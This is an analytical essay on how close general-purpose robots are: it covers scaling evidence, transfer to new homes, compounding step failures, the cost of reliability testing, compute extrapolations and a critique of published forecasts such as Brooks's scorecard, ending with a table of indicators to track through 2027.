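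Furniture assembly is further away. The best robot in the review, from Berkeley, could position one type of plank, and the last plank needed a purpose-built handle. The robot did not use tools or work with screws or brackets, and nobody showed it building a second piece of furniture.

### How much does speed matter?

Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain think this is not the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is 140 hours a week against a worker's 40, so a robot that is 3.5 times slower produces the same amount, and one that is ten times slower produces about a third as much. In factories, longer hours therefore make up for slowness only in the fastest robots, and they don't help where a robot must keep pace with a conveyor. Speed matters less in homes, where a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

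### Why transfer matters more than peak success

The second of the four conditions is that lower error improves many tasks at once. A high success rate on one task is weak evidence for this, because a developer can raise that rate by recording more demonstrations of the task. Better evidence would be a robot that succeeds with objects, places and jobs outside its training.

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympics", a set of 15 household challenges such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. The company used only cameras, although Holson had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors.

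Physical Intelligence's average success rate on its Olympic tasks was about 52%. At that rate, a robot has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, so a video of one success is weak evidence of reliability. The company collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks, which suggests that its pretraining was broadly useful. But Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key the right way without looking at the keyhole, a sign that it had trained on that lock.

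Holson thinks such a robot might fail if the table, the lighting or the sock were different. He estimates that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data as the last. If nine hours of data covers one set-up, two steps would take 900 hours for a single chore. Black and colleagues also called generalisation a bigger challenge than dexterity when they announced π0.5.

The most widely deployed robots provide little evidence of scaling if the standard is how well skills transfer to new settings. Warehouse operators can arrange shelves, lighting and conveyors to suit a robot, so Stretch can unload 50 million boxes without much transfer. A home robot would need more transfer, because household objects change, as when someone buys a new duvet. GEN-1's 99% results are also limited as evidence of transfer.

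π0.5 and Helix 2.5 are more relevant. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it came close to a model trained on the test homes themselves. Helix 2.5's pretraining improved three different chores in unfamiliar homes, though Figure had trained the robot on all three elsewhere. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, still sees a substantial gap between such results and dependable housework.

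Robots do much worse over a wider range of chores. They fail at 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). Figure could test the second condition more directly by giving Helix 2.5 a fourth chore with no task-specific training, as Generalist did with GEN-1.5 on short tasks.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

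Robots must succeed more often than chatbots to be useful, because a user can easily regenerate an answer with a wrong word but can't restore a glass that a robot has dropped and broken. The required success rate is even higher for long tasks.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the task:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The robot completes the whole task about 82% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates and for a task with 100 steps.

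| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

This problem is separate from the growth of small errors within a movement, because it arises even if every step starts from a perfect position. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the robot never recovers. If the robot could detect and correct half of its failures, the 82% would rise to 90%. In one of Figure's videos, Helix 2.5 missed the last item on the floor, changed its angle and picked the item up on the second attempt. Retrying can fix a failure to pick up a toy, but it can't undo a broken glass or an overcooked egg.

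Companies can also choose jobs where failures do little harm. Vulcan calls a person when it cannot handle an item, and someone can refold a Dyna towel that fails the quality check. A robot with a 1% failure rate can earn money in both jobs, but that rate would be unacceptable for carrying hot soup.

### The cost of measuring reliability

Proving that a robot is reliable takes many attempts. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts would be 0.99ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, that chance has to fall to 5%:

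n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298

To show a failure rate below 1%, a developer needs about 300 attempts without a failure, or about 470 if one fails. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and matching the upper end of the Chinese sorting benchmark, 0.05%, takes about 6,000.

Robots can complete many trials quickly when the task is handling parcels. Figure's robots handled 6,000 in less than five hours. Testing housework is much slower. If folding a set of towels takes five minutes and preparing the next trial takes two, 300 trials take 35 hours. A scaling experiment that tested eight models on ten such tasks would take 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks on one robot. At $30 an hour, the starting pay listed for Figure's data collectors, the wages alone would come to $84,000. Many university groups cannot afford that, though a large company can.

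Three hundred successes in the same kitchen cannot show that a robot will work in another home, so a test of whether its skills transfer needs many places as well as many attempts. Figure rented 30 homes for its 420 trials. According to 腾讯科技, the company also gave each trial its own starting arrangement and used an AI model and human reviewers to check that the objects were absent from the task-specific data.

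Language-model developers avoid nearly all of this work because a computer can run thousands of exam questions overnight. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robot tests need costly hardware or large simulations, and that tests on real robots also need someone to reset the scene.

RoboArena, a shared testing service, has volunteers compare two policies at a time to reduce the cost of testing. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that the results produce an Elo rating, like a chess player's, from relatively few trials. Some volunteer teams have not finished all their assigned comparisons, which could bias the rankings if a team stops when its own policy is losing. Elo ratings also measure policies only relative to each other, so a factory manager would not know whether the best one fails once in 20 attempts or once in 2,000.

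The expense gives researchers a strong reason to rely on action prediction error, even though that measure did not show which policy was better in ScaleVLA's charger test.

### Has lower prediction error reached customers?

In laboratories, pretraining has lowered error and raised success rates together, as in the GEN-0 and Xiaomi experiments. Pretraining is much less closely linked to commercial deployment. Rivière and Denain found that commercially deployed robots mostly do simple tasks that purpose-built systems already handle well, while companies use large pretrained models for harder tasks that are not yet reliable enough to sell. Most of the 2026 deployment figures are therefore weak evidence about robot scaling laws.

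Dyna is a partial exception, because it sells a service based on a pretrained model. Its towel folding passes inspection 99% of the time, yet its model pretrained on a million hours of human video averaged only 53% across 14 tasks. The models and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that Dyna's commercial success depends heavily on specialising in one job. Amazon may provide a better test, because HumanoidMegaHub lists a December report that a 62-billion-parameter Amazon model is already running on 500 robots. If Amazon reported both prediction error and failures per thousand picks for successive versions, outsiders could see whether better predictions lead to fewer failures in the warehouse.

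Defenders of scaling can reply that language models also improved long before they were commercially useful. GPT-2 had few business uses in 2019, and GPT-3 was mainly a tool for developers in 2020. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost three years after Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. Judging those laws by sales in 2020 would have meant dismissing a trend that was already well supported.

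This is a good reason not to treat weak robot sales as evidence against scaling. But GPT-3 showed its breadth before it brought in much revenue. It could attempt translation, arithmetic and question answering without separate training for each. Robots have shown much less breadth so far.

The delay may also be longer for robots. Holson notes that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. ChatGPT could attract users while it still made frequent mistakes, because people could read an answer before acting on it. Robots that fold towels or sort parcels may also attract users before they are reliable, since their mistakes are easy to correct. For robots that handle glassware or hot pans, the delay will probably be closer to Waymo's 15 years.

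## How forecasters have tried to date the transition

Forecasts for robots range from a quick success like ChatGPT's to a 15-year wait like Waymo's. Forecasters have compared robots with particular GPT models, extrapolated the growth in training compute, published dated predictions or collected other people's, and written scenarios. They often forecast different events, from a robot that tries to do whatever it is told to one that runs a household alone.

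### Which GPT model do robots resemble?

TechCrunch published *AI robotics' 'GPT moment' is near* in November 2023. Three years later, commentators were arguing about which GPT model robots were now comparable to.

The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* points to robots' trouble with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. In April 2026, *Bessemer Predicts*, from Bessemer Venture Partners, a venture-capital firm with several robotics investments, put the field slightly further along, at a "GPT-2.5 moment" (OpenAI never released a model by that name). It describes robot models as having real abilities but falling well short of the 99.9% reliability that customers need.

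After Generalist released GEN-1.5 in August, Radical Ventures, which has invested in the company, wrote that unnamed researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and other laboratories had called the model the "GPT-3 moment for robotics". Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, had already compared the company's previous model with GPT-3 in an interview with Forbes.

Gao Yang, chief scientist of the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, expects to reach "the GPT-3.0 milestone by mid-2027", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026). By this Gao means that a person will be able to tell a robot what to do, and the robot will take reasonable steps to attempt it. This definition doesn't require success, so a robot that attempted every task but failed half the time would qualify. The article's opening sentence goes further, predicting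 that humanoids will complete most general-purpose tasks by then.

Each label implies a date for a robot equivalent of GPT-4 if robots now progress as fast as language models did. GPT-4 came out 49 months after GPT-2 and 34 months after GPT-3. The last column of the table instead treats each label as a level of training compute and assumes that compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, Epoch AI's trend for robot models. The table counts the GPT-2 label from January 2026 and places GPT-2.5 halfway between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

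| Label | Counted from | GPT-4 equivalent on the language models' schedule | GPT-4 equivalent if compute grows 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | January 2026 | early 2030 | early 2032 |
| GPT-2.5 | April 2026 | late 2029 | late 2030 |
| GPT-3 | August 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2029 |
| GPT-3 by mid-2027 | mid-2027 | spring 2030 | spring 2030 |

If robots keep to the language models' schedule, all four dates fall within a year of each other, because GPT-3 came only 15 months after GPT-2. Whether robots are labeled GPT-2 or GPT-3 therefore matters much less than whether they keep to that schedule. The label matters more if compute sets the pace, because choosing GPT-2 instead of GPT-3 then adds nearly three years to the forecast.

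The schedule depends on robot developers adding data as quickly as language-model developers did. Bessemer recognizes this problem and expects the industry to spend over $3 billion on robot data in two years. But it estimates that the world has about 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data in total, although Generalist alone had more than half a million hours that month. Bessemer's estimate may leave out recordings from handheld grippers.

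Bessemer also quotes two founders on timing. Brad Porter of Cobot expects robotics' ChatGPT moment sooner than most people realise, while Philipp Wu thinks general-purpose robots are at least five years away. Bessemer concludes that both are right because they are describing different things. That may be true, but a forecast that includes both views is very hard to prove wrong.

### Does GEN-1.5 match GPT-3?

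Generalist AI reports one-shot scores of 59% for GEN-1.5 and about 45% for GPT-3. Comparing these is fairer than using GEN-1.5's 83%, which took further training. The one-shot comparison still understates GEN-1.5 in one respect, because many of GPT-3's tests were multiple choice and it could get some answers right by guessing, whereas a robot moving at random would almost never open a jar.

GPT-3's abilities were much broader, though. Its average covered 42 language benchmarks, while GEN-1.5's covered ten short tasks. Those tasks last about six seconds on average, according to *actuate 2026 takeaways*, Getsiv's (2026) notes from a robotics conference. Getsiv concludes that specialised robots have had their GPT-3 moment but general-purpose robots have not.

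OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. This gave forecasters a reason to expect the next model to gain even more. Generalist has reported one-shot learning in only one model, so nobody outside the company can identify a similar trend.

Radical Ventures overstates the result when it says that GEN-1.5 had never seen the tools it improvised with. Generalist says only that, to its knowledge, no training recording shows a dustpan used the way the robot used it. Like GPT-3, GEN-1.5 can pick up a task from an example. This similarity is important, but it would be a better guide to dates if the field had an agreed test of generality. Welch, Toews and Qiu of Radical Ventures themselves describe robotics as a field without clear benchmarks.

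### Extending the compute trend

Epoch AI's figures allow a more exact calculation. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The trend for leading robot models stood at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of August 2025 and was growing 4.5 times a year:

ln(2.1 × 10²⁵ / 2.3 × 10²⁴) / ln(4.5) ≈ 1.5 years

Robot models would therefore match GPT-4's compute in about January 2027, if we include the compute that robot developers inherit from language and vision models. The largest robot-specific training run used about 10²³ FLOP in June 2025. At the same growth rate, robot-specific runs would take 3.6 years to reach GPT-4's compute, in early 2029. The table shows how the date changes with the starting point and the growth rate.

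| Starting point | Growth per year | Date of matching GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Trend including inherited compute, August 2025 | 4.5 times | January 2027 |
| The same trend without the two PaLM systems | 4.4 times | August 2027 |
| Largest robot-specific run, June 2025 | 4.5 times | early 2029 |
| Robot-specific compute still at 10²³ FLOP in December 2026 | 4.5 times | mid-2030 |
| Largest robot-specific run, June 2025 | 2.3 times | late 2031 |

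The first date is weeks away, and a robot may already have passed that level of compute. Under Epoch's rule for inherited compute, a team can raise its compute total enormously by connecting a large language model to a robot arm. A robot can therefore reach the threshold without any extra training on physical data, so the date is a poor guide to what robots will be able to do.

The 2029 date is based on the right kind of training, but it depends on a doubtful growth rate. Robot-specific compute seems to have grown only about 2.3 times a year since 2019, with no clear sign of a jump in 2026.

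Data is a further obstacle. A 10.5-billion-parameter policy would need 9 million to 93 million hours of data. At its launch rate, Figure's app would take between seven months and six years to receive that much, before any filtering.

Even if a developer managed it, matching GPT-4's compute would not guarantee a model as general as GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on text about almost everything people write about. A robot model trained with as much compute only on recordings of towel folding would be very good at folding towels, but it would not have broad skills. But better training methods could give robots broad skills with less compute than GPT-4 used, in which case the 2029 estimate would be too late.

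This kind of extrapolation worked well for some properties of language models. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, though specific abilities were harder to predict. Robot forecasters have less to work with, because nobody has published a formula that links a manipulation policy's training compute to its success rate. They can at least test the assumed growth in compute by checking whether robot-specific compute reaches about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2027, the level needed to stay on course for early 2029.

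### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has one of the longest public records of dated robot predictions. On 1 January 2018, he made predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that an event would happen no earlier than a certain year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), he scored seven of the predictions early, including three in the table.

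| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | Correct; no robot has reliably shown even one such task |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 for a laboratory demonstration, 2028 in use | Correct; no plausible demonstration yet |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 for a demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product, 2035 for an affordable one | Still open; no demonstration yet |
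| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, he hopes) | Still open |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct; Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and plans ten in 2026 |

Brooks has been a better guide than the company founders who promised capable robots much sooner. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the machines to be in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Manufacturers shipped 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. Brooks also reproduces a slide from one of his 1998 talks with much the same sales pitch that humanoid companies make today.

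But it is easy to score well in this format. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes too soon, so someone who wrote 2100 beside every item would almost never be wrong. Brooks says he was "a little too optimistic" overall, but dates that turn out to be too early still count as correct. His record is good evidence that robots would not arrive by the dates he ruled out, but it does little to help estimate when they will.

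Brooks also scores himself generously in places. In 2018, he predicted that a widely accepted next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that big thing, though they are a form of deep learning. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area of one city. Waymo already seems to offer this. He still lists the prediction as open, probably because remote staff sometimes help Waymo's cars. He was stricter with himself on the 50-city prediction, where he agreed to count services with remote help.

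Brooks's main forecast for the next decade is "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He assumes that developers are collecting the wrong data, chiefly because most recordings leave out touch. The word "pathetic" is too vague for anyone to resolve the forecast, and Brooks accepts that deployed dexterity could improve markedly without contradicting it. He also notes that companies have not shown a robot hand grasping objects it cannot see, or handling several small objects at once, which suggests a better test. A robot that did both reliably in a customer's building before 2036 would be strong evidence against his forecast.

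### What happened with self-driving cars

Brooks's argument about robots draws heavily on the history of self-driving cars. The term "self-driving car" originally meant a car that anyone could own and that would drive itself anywhere. It now mostly means a taxi service in selected cities, where staff advise the cars remotely and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. Some stopped and sent staff requests for confirmation, which arrived faster than the staff could answer them. The delays added to the city's traffic jams. A robot company could have the same problem if hundreds of machines in different homes needed help at once.

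General Motors suspended its Cruise taxi service in late 2023 and closed the business a year later. But Waymo kept growing and now provides 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Getsiv. People who expected driverless cars everywhere by 2020 were badly wrong, and so were people who concluded from the delays that the business would never work.

Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to drift in the same way, first to machines with wheels instead of feet and later to machines with one arm or three, many of them with simple grippers. Spirit AI already describes its Moz1, which works on production lines at the battery maker CATL, as a wheeled humanoid. A forecast of the number of humanoids in 2030 therefore needs a definition fixed now, or it could come true only because the term's meaning has changed.

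### Surveys, forecasting sites and expert estimates

In 2016, the research project AI Impacts and several academics asked machine-learning researchers when AI would match people at various tasks. The median forecast gave an even chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee by about 2022. It gave an even chance that AI could write a good high-school essay by 2026.

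The researchers expected robots to fold laundry before AI could write essays, but essays came first. Chatbots were writing decent ones by the end of 2022, while in February 2026 Rivière and Denain still found robots far slower than people at folding laundry. The survey collected dates but not the respondents' assumptions about data, so it is hard to say exactly why they were wrong. One plausible reason is that few of them foresaw how much a model could learn from text already on the web, while laundry had no such supply of recordings. Forecasters who expect robots to improve as fast as language models did could be making the opposite mistake, by overestimating how much robots can learn from the data available.

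Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a long-running question about when general AI will arrive. To qualify, a system must follow instructions to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or do something equivalent. It must also pass a two-hour Turing test and score highly on exam and programming questions. Because the forecast is for the date when a system can do all of these, it doesn't show how much of the wait forecasters attribute to the robot test. The question could also resolve years before robots can assemble things dependably, because a single successful assembly is enough. A separate question that required nine successes in ten attempts would be more useful to robotics forecasters.

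Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave more specific dates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), recorded in September 2025 or shortly before. He expected general-purpose systems to be doing narrow jobs within one or two years and broader work in homes within five. According to the podcast, his median date for robots running households entirely on their own is 2030.

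The first forecast is on course if one company is enough to meet it, since Dyna's robots fold towels for paying customers. The household forecast is far more ambitious. Brooks does not expect a robot that can get around most US homes before 2030, even an expensive one, and Levine gives a 50% chance that a robot will be able to do all the housework by then. Gao also thinks homes are much harder for robots than shops or factories, and expects robots to be doing only simple commercial service jobs by late 2028. All three have a commercial interest, since Levine and Gao develop general robot models and Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

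Levine's forecast assumes a flywheel, in which working robots collect data that improves the next version, which puts more robots to work. It therefore depends less on paid demonstrations than the GPT comparisons do. A median date of 2030 is hard to refute, because it leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later. The flywheel assumption is easier to test, and would be wrong if robots worked for tens of thousands of hours in customers' buildings and still needed human help about as often as at the start.

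### Scenarios for the next twenty years

*Android Dreams* (2025), a scenario by someone who had worked on AI for robots at Tesla and Dyna, predicts that AI-controlled robots will account for half of the world's GDP by 2045. It assumes that several new AI strategies already offer a clear path to general-purpose robots. Its announcement, reproduced in Gold's *Research Notes*, predicts "EGI [embodied general intelligence] by 2031 and more robots than humans by 2045".

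The prediction about numbers depends heavily on what counts as a robot. Suppose the world has 9.4 billion people in 2045 and started with the 20,000 humanoids that companies installed in 2025:

(9.4 billion / 20,000)^(1/20) ≈ 1.92

The number of humanoids would have to grow by 92% a year for 20 years. Brooks points out that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, and calls that very high for any complex technology. At 38% a year, 20,000 humanoids would become about 13 million by 2045. But if household cleaning robots count, the number of robots would need to grow by only 29% a year, starting from the 55 million sold by a company Brooks co-founded.

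Bessemer quotes one of its partners, Jeremy Levine, as expecting 100,000 times as many robots within 10 to 20 years. Multiplying those 55 million cleaning robots by 100,000 gives 5.5 trillion, or nearly 700 for every person alive.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* assumes that very capable AI arrives first and asks how quickly good robots would follow. It gives no date, but argues that robots would lag even if AI designed the best possible training method, because they need physical trials and can't be tested entirely on a computer as chatbots can.

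Today's robot hands are also weak. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand, compared with 9 for a hand that NASA built and 4 for one of the most advanced commercial hands. Stronger and more sensitive hands will require new materials, sensors and artificial muscles. AI could suggest designs, but somebody would still have to build them and test whether they survive a month of hard use.

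One reader objects, reasonably, in a comment on the essay that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely after hours of practice, so a sufficiently capable AI could learn to operate existing robots without a separate programme of robot research. This is a version of Amelia Michael's argument that frontier models could bypass the slow collection of robot data.

The early evidence is mixed, since GPT-6 Astra did very well with a simulated arm but badly with simulated hands. Researchers could settle the disagreement by giving an AI and a trained human operator the same real robot, the same cameras and the same few hours of practice. If the AI did as well as the human, the reader would have a strong case, but if both failed, the essay would be right that the hands are the problem.

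People who follow AI closely disagree just as widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could keep running and growing if every human died, which would probably require robots that can maintain power stations and chip factories. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it may never happen.

Self-driving cars are also a useful precedent. Early scenarios were right that cars would carry passengers without a driver, but wrong about who would own the cars and how many people would work behind the scenes. Those details determined how quickly the service could spread.

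### Indicators a forecaster could track

The table lists measurements that could distinguish between these forecasts by the end of 2027. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but each is well above what developers have shown so far and specific enough for two people to agree on whether it has been met.

| Indicator | Latest result | Threshold for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting success rates | Figure predicted action error one doubling of data ahead | A forecast published before training, for at least ten tasks and ten times the data, that is right to within five percentage points |
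| Robot-specific training compute | about 10²³ FLOP in mid-2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one model |
| New chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% on three chores that Figure had trained for | 80% on ten chores with no training on those chores |
| Learning from one demonstration | 59% on tasks of about six seconds | 59% on tasks of one minute |
| Object-handling tasks with a deployment grade from Epoch AI | 1 of 11 in February 2026 | 4 of 11 |
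| Human help for working robots | no common public measure | at most one intervention per 100 hours, over 10,000 hours in customers' buildings |
| General AI model operating real robot hands | GPT-6 Astra scored 17 out of 100 in simulation | As many successes as a trained human operator on the same robot |

The row on new chores is the most direct test of generality. If a robot passed it in 2027, Levine's forecast of 2030 would look reasonable, and the result would be hard to reconcile with Brooks's forecast for the next decade. How much human help a robot needs matters more to businesses. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether self-driving taxis make money, and the same is likely true of robots that clean or cook.

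Compute is the easiest measure to misread. A company could pass the compute threshold by training on far more video of the same few jobs, and its robot might still fail at a chore it wasn't trained on. For tests on real robots, forecasters should insist that someone other than the developer chooses the tasks and reports every attempt.
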